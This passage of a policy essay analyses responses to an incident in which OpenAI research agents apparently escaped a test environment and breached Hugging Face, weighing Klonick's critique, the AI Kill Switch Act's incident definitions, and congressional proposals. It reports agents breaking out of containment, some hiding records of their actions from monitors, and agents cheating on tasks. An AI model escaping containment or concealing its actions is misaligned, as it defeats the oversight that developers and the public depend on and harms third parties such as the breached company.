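| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | A company's tool caused harm | Liability for the company |

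Everyone in the table wanted a remedy from outside the companies. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill is the mildest proposal and comes closest to the critics' prediction, since it responds to a rogue agent with technical guidelines. Lieu and Moran started from a similar description but asked for emergency powers.

Officials also did not keep to one description. In their letter, the attorneys general focused on OpenAI's failure to check that its test environment was secure, and accused it of "irresponsible products and conduct". In the Iowa Attorney General's accompanying press release, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, Bird blamed a badly managed test but also said that "The AI weaponized itself". Ferguson was more consistent. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him saying that he avoided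 the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He wanted companies to pay for the harm their products do, though he had no new law in mind.

The article also reports that the FTC took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach made the investigation more urgent but did not start it.

### Klonick's argument about OpenAI's account

In an essay published eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Kate Klonick identified three explanations for the breach. Enthusiasts thought the models had broken out because they were so good, and people worried about extinction agreed but were alarmed by it. Many security specialists thought OpenAI had done its job badly. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

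Klonick argues that OpenAI's own account favoured the first two explanations. It described models determined enough to fight their way out, so the apology "doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI also gained business from the repair, because Hugging Face joined the programme that gives trusted customers OpenAI's models for cyber defence. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value and so helps to sell its products. She does not think OpenAI staged the breach.

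She argues that legislators who accept such an account will look for a way to stop an overpowerful machine and choose a kill switch. She expects them to neglect the failures she sees in the evidence, which are those of an ordinary company cutting corners. She wants Congress to "regulate the door" that someone left open, through incident reports, independent audits, liability and security standards, all of which would suit any careless firm.

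A kill switch that the government can order a company to use is still a severe outside limit, though it targets the machine. So even if Klonick is right, the framing has not protected OpenAI from regulation, contrary to what the original charge implies.

The dates don't fit her account of how the bill came about. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI gave its version. OpenAI's description may have helped the bill win support, but Lieu's office had already drafted the bill by then. A longer-standing fear of losing control of AI is a more likely origin.

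Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, disputes that OpenAI gained from telling the story this way. He doubts that any benefit outweighs the damage of OpenAI admitting that it could not control its model and did not notice the attack for days. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He also thinks people can hold a company responsible for its models and still believe that it does not fully control them. The lack of control makes the responsibility more pressing, since a company that can't predict its model has more reason to build a secure test environment.

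### Whether the kill switch bill would have covered the breach

The bill's terms are the best evidence for Klonick's argument. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, and a company would have to obey while it appealed. Breaking the rules could cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

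A covered incident is one of four things:

- The system resists a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides what it can do, intends or has done from the people monitoring it.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

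The last of these is almost the definition of misalignment, so here the misalignment framing has become a legal trigger for government intervention. The agents at OpenAI seem to fit that description, and METR found that some of them disguised records of their own actions, which fits the clause on hiding.

But all four count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the bill would "probably not" have applied.

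A government lawyer's one good reply would be that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and nobody was controlling the environment once the agents had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

Some exclusion of this kind makes sense, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and a company that had to report every bad result might test less. But the drafters seem to have assumed that whatever happened in a test would stay in the test environment. They could close the gap by excluding only incidents that never leave it. The department could not make this change itself, because it can revise the definitions of which companies and systems the bill covers but not of what counts as an incident.

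The bill might also not cover the model that did most of the damage. It applies to a company that offers a system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI very likely qualifies through the models it sells, but an unreleased research model has no customers and no revenue. A court could decide that a company covered for one model is covered for all of them, or that each model must qualify separately. The bill also excludes models that anyone can download, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

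Even a bill without these gaps would have done little in July, because a company can't shut down an attack it hasn't noticed. According to the letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and its allies, OpenAI learned its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI. Klonick's audits of containment and testing would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

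She is less persuasive in treating the bill as a rival to her own list, because the bill's 15-day reports are a form of incident reporting. But the bill exempts companies' submissions from freedom of information laws, so the public might still have to rely on a company's goodwill to learn about incidents.

Klonick also thinks the government already has a kill switch in its export controls, which it used in June to take two of Anthropic's models offline. Lieu answers that the June order shows why a law is necessary. Officials had to improvise with a trade rule, without defined thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill at least allows intermediate steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

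### People who blame the models and still want outside rules

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, starts from the diagnosis that Klonick distrusts. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she argues that the industry had long expected such an incident and that its best scientists still don't know how to prevent one. She thinks AI agents have a strong tendency to cheat on their tasks and sometimes to hide it. Yet she doesn't ask for a kill switch. She is concerned that policy concentrates on the release of models, while companies use their most advanced systems internally, where nobody outside can see.

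She would begin by running the existing pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best model inside each company. Later, governments could borrow from banking, where teams of regulators work inside the largest banks, and from biology, where laboratories must meet stricter safety standards for more dangerous material. She also wants incident reporting. Most of these proposals are close to Klonick's, although the two disagree about how much of the fault lay in the models. This similarity is hard to reconcile with Klonick's view that the existential framing systematically selects the wrong rules.

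ControlAI supports an international ban on superintelligence and a kill switch. Its head, Andrea Miotti, compared frontier models to biological weapons after the breach, and both ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed Lieu's bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Evidently, neither group dropped its stronger demand because it had endorsed a milder outside remedy.

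Others argue that fear of misalignment got legislators to act at all. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, as saying that until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told them that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge thought the breach might not prompt regulation by itself, but noted that it came soon after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials with its ability to find security flaws.

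The Senate investigation gives this argument some support. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to strengthen his case. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with such a warning that week, so it is hard to tell how much the breach influenced senators and how much his warning did. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face asked for regulation in July, but on 9 September, the date of Hawley's letter, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, which a company may prefer to investigations by dozens of states.

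### Congress after the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will join the House leadership as chair of the Democratic caucus. He wanted his bill to pass before the old Congress ended, but it was still in committee on 26 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

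The kill switch is now one of several proposed remedies. AP lists the leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules, and reports that some members of Congress favour a kill switch. Klonick feared that a bad first choice would shut out better ones, but Congress has not yet made a first choice, and much of her list is on its agenda.

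Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Her version would also add audits of companies that use AI to build successor AI systems with little human involvement. Those audits would cover some of the internal use that worries Toner. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

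More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes when an AI system malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats also intend to examine how companies disclose safety incidents. They have not decided who would lead this work, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI that would take over part of their jurisdiction.

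President Trump remains the larger obstacle. He has resisted calls to slow AI down and prefers to rely on the Justice Department and existing law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Moran's co-sponsorship of the kill switch bill and Hawley's investigation show that some Republicans want outside limits on AI companies, but neither has had to vote against the president on such limits.
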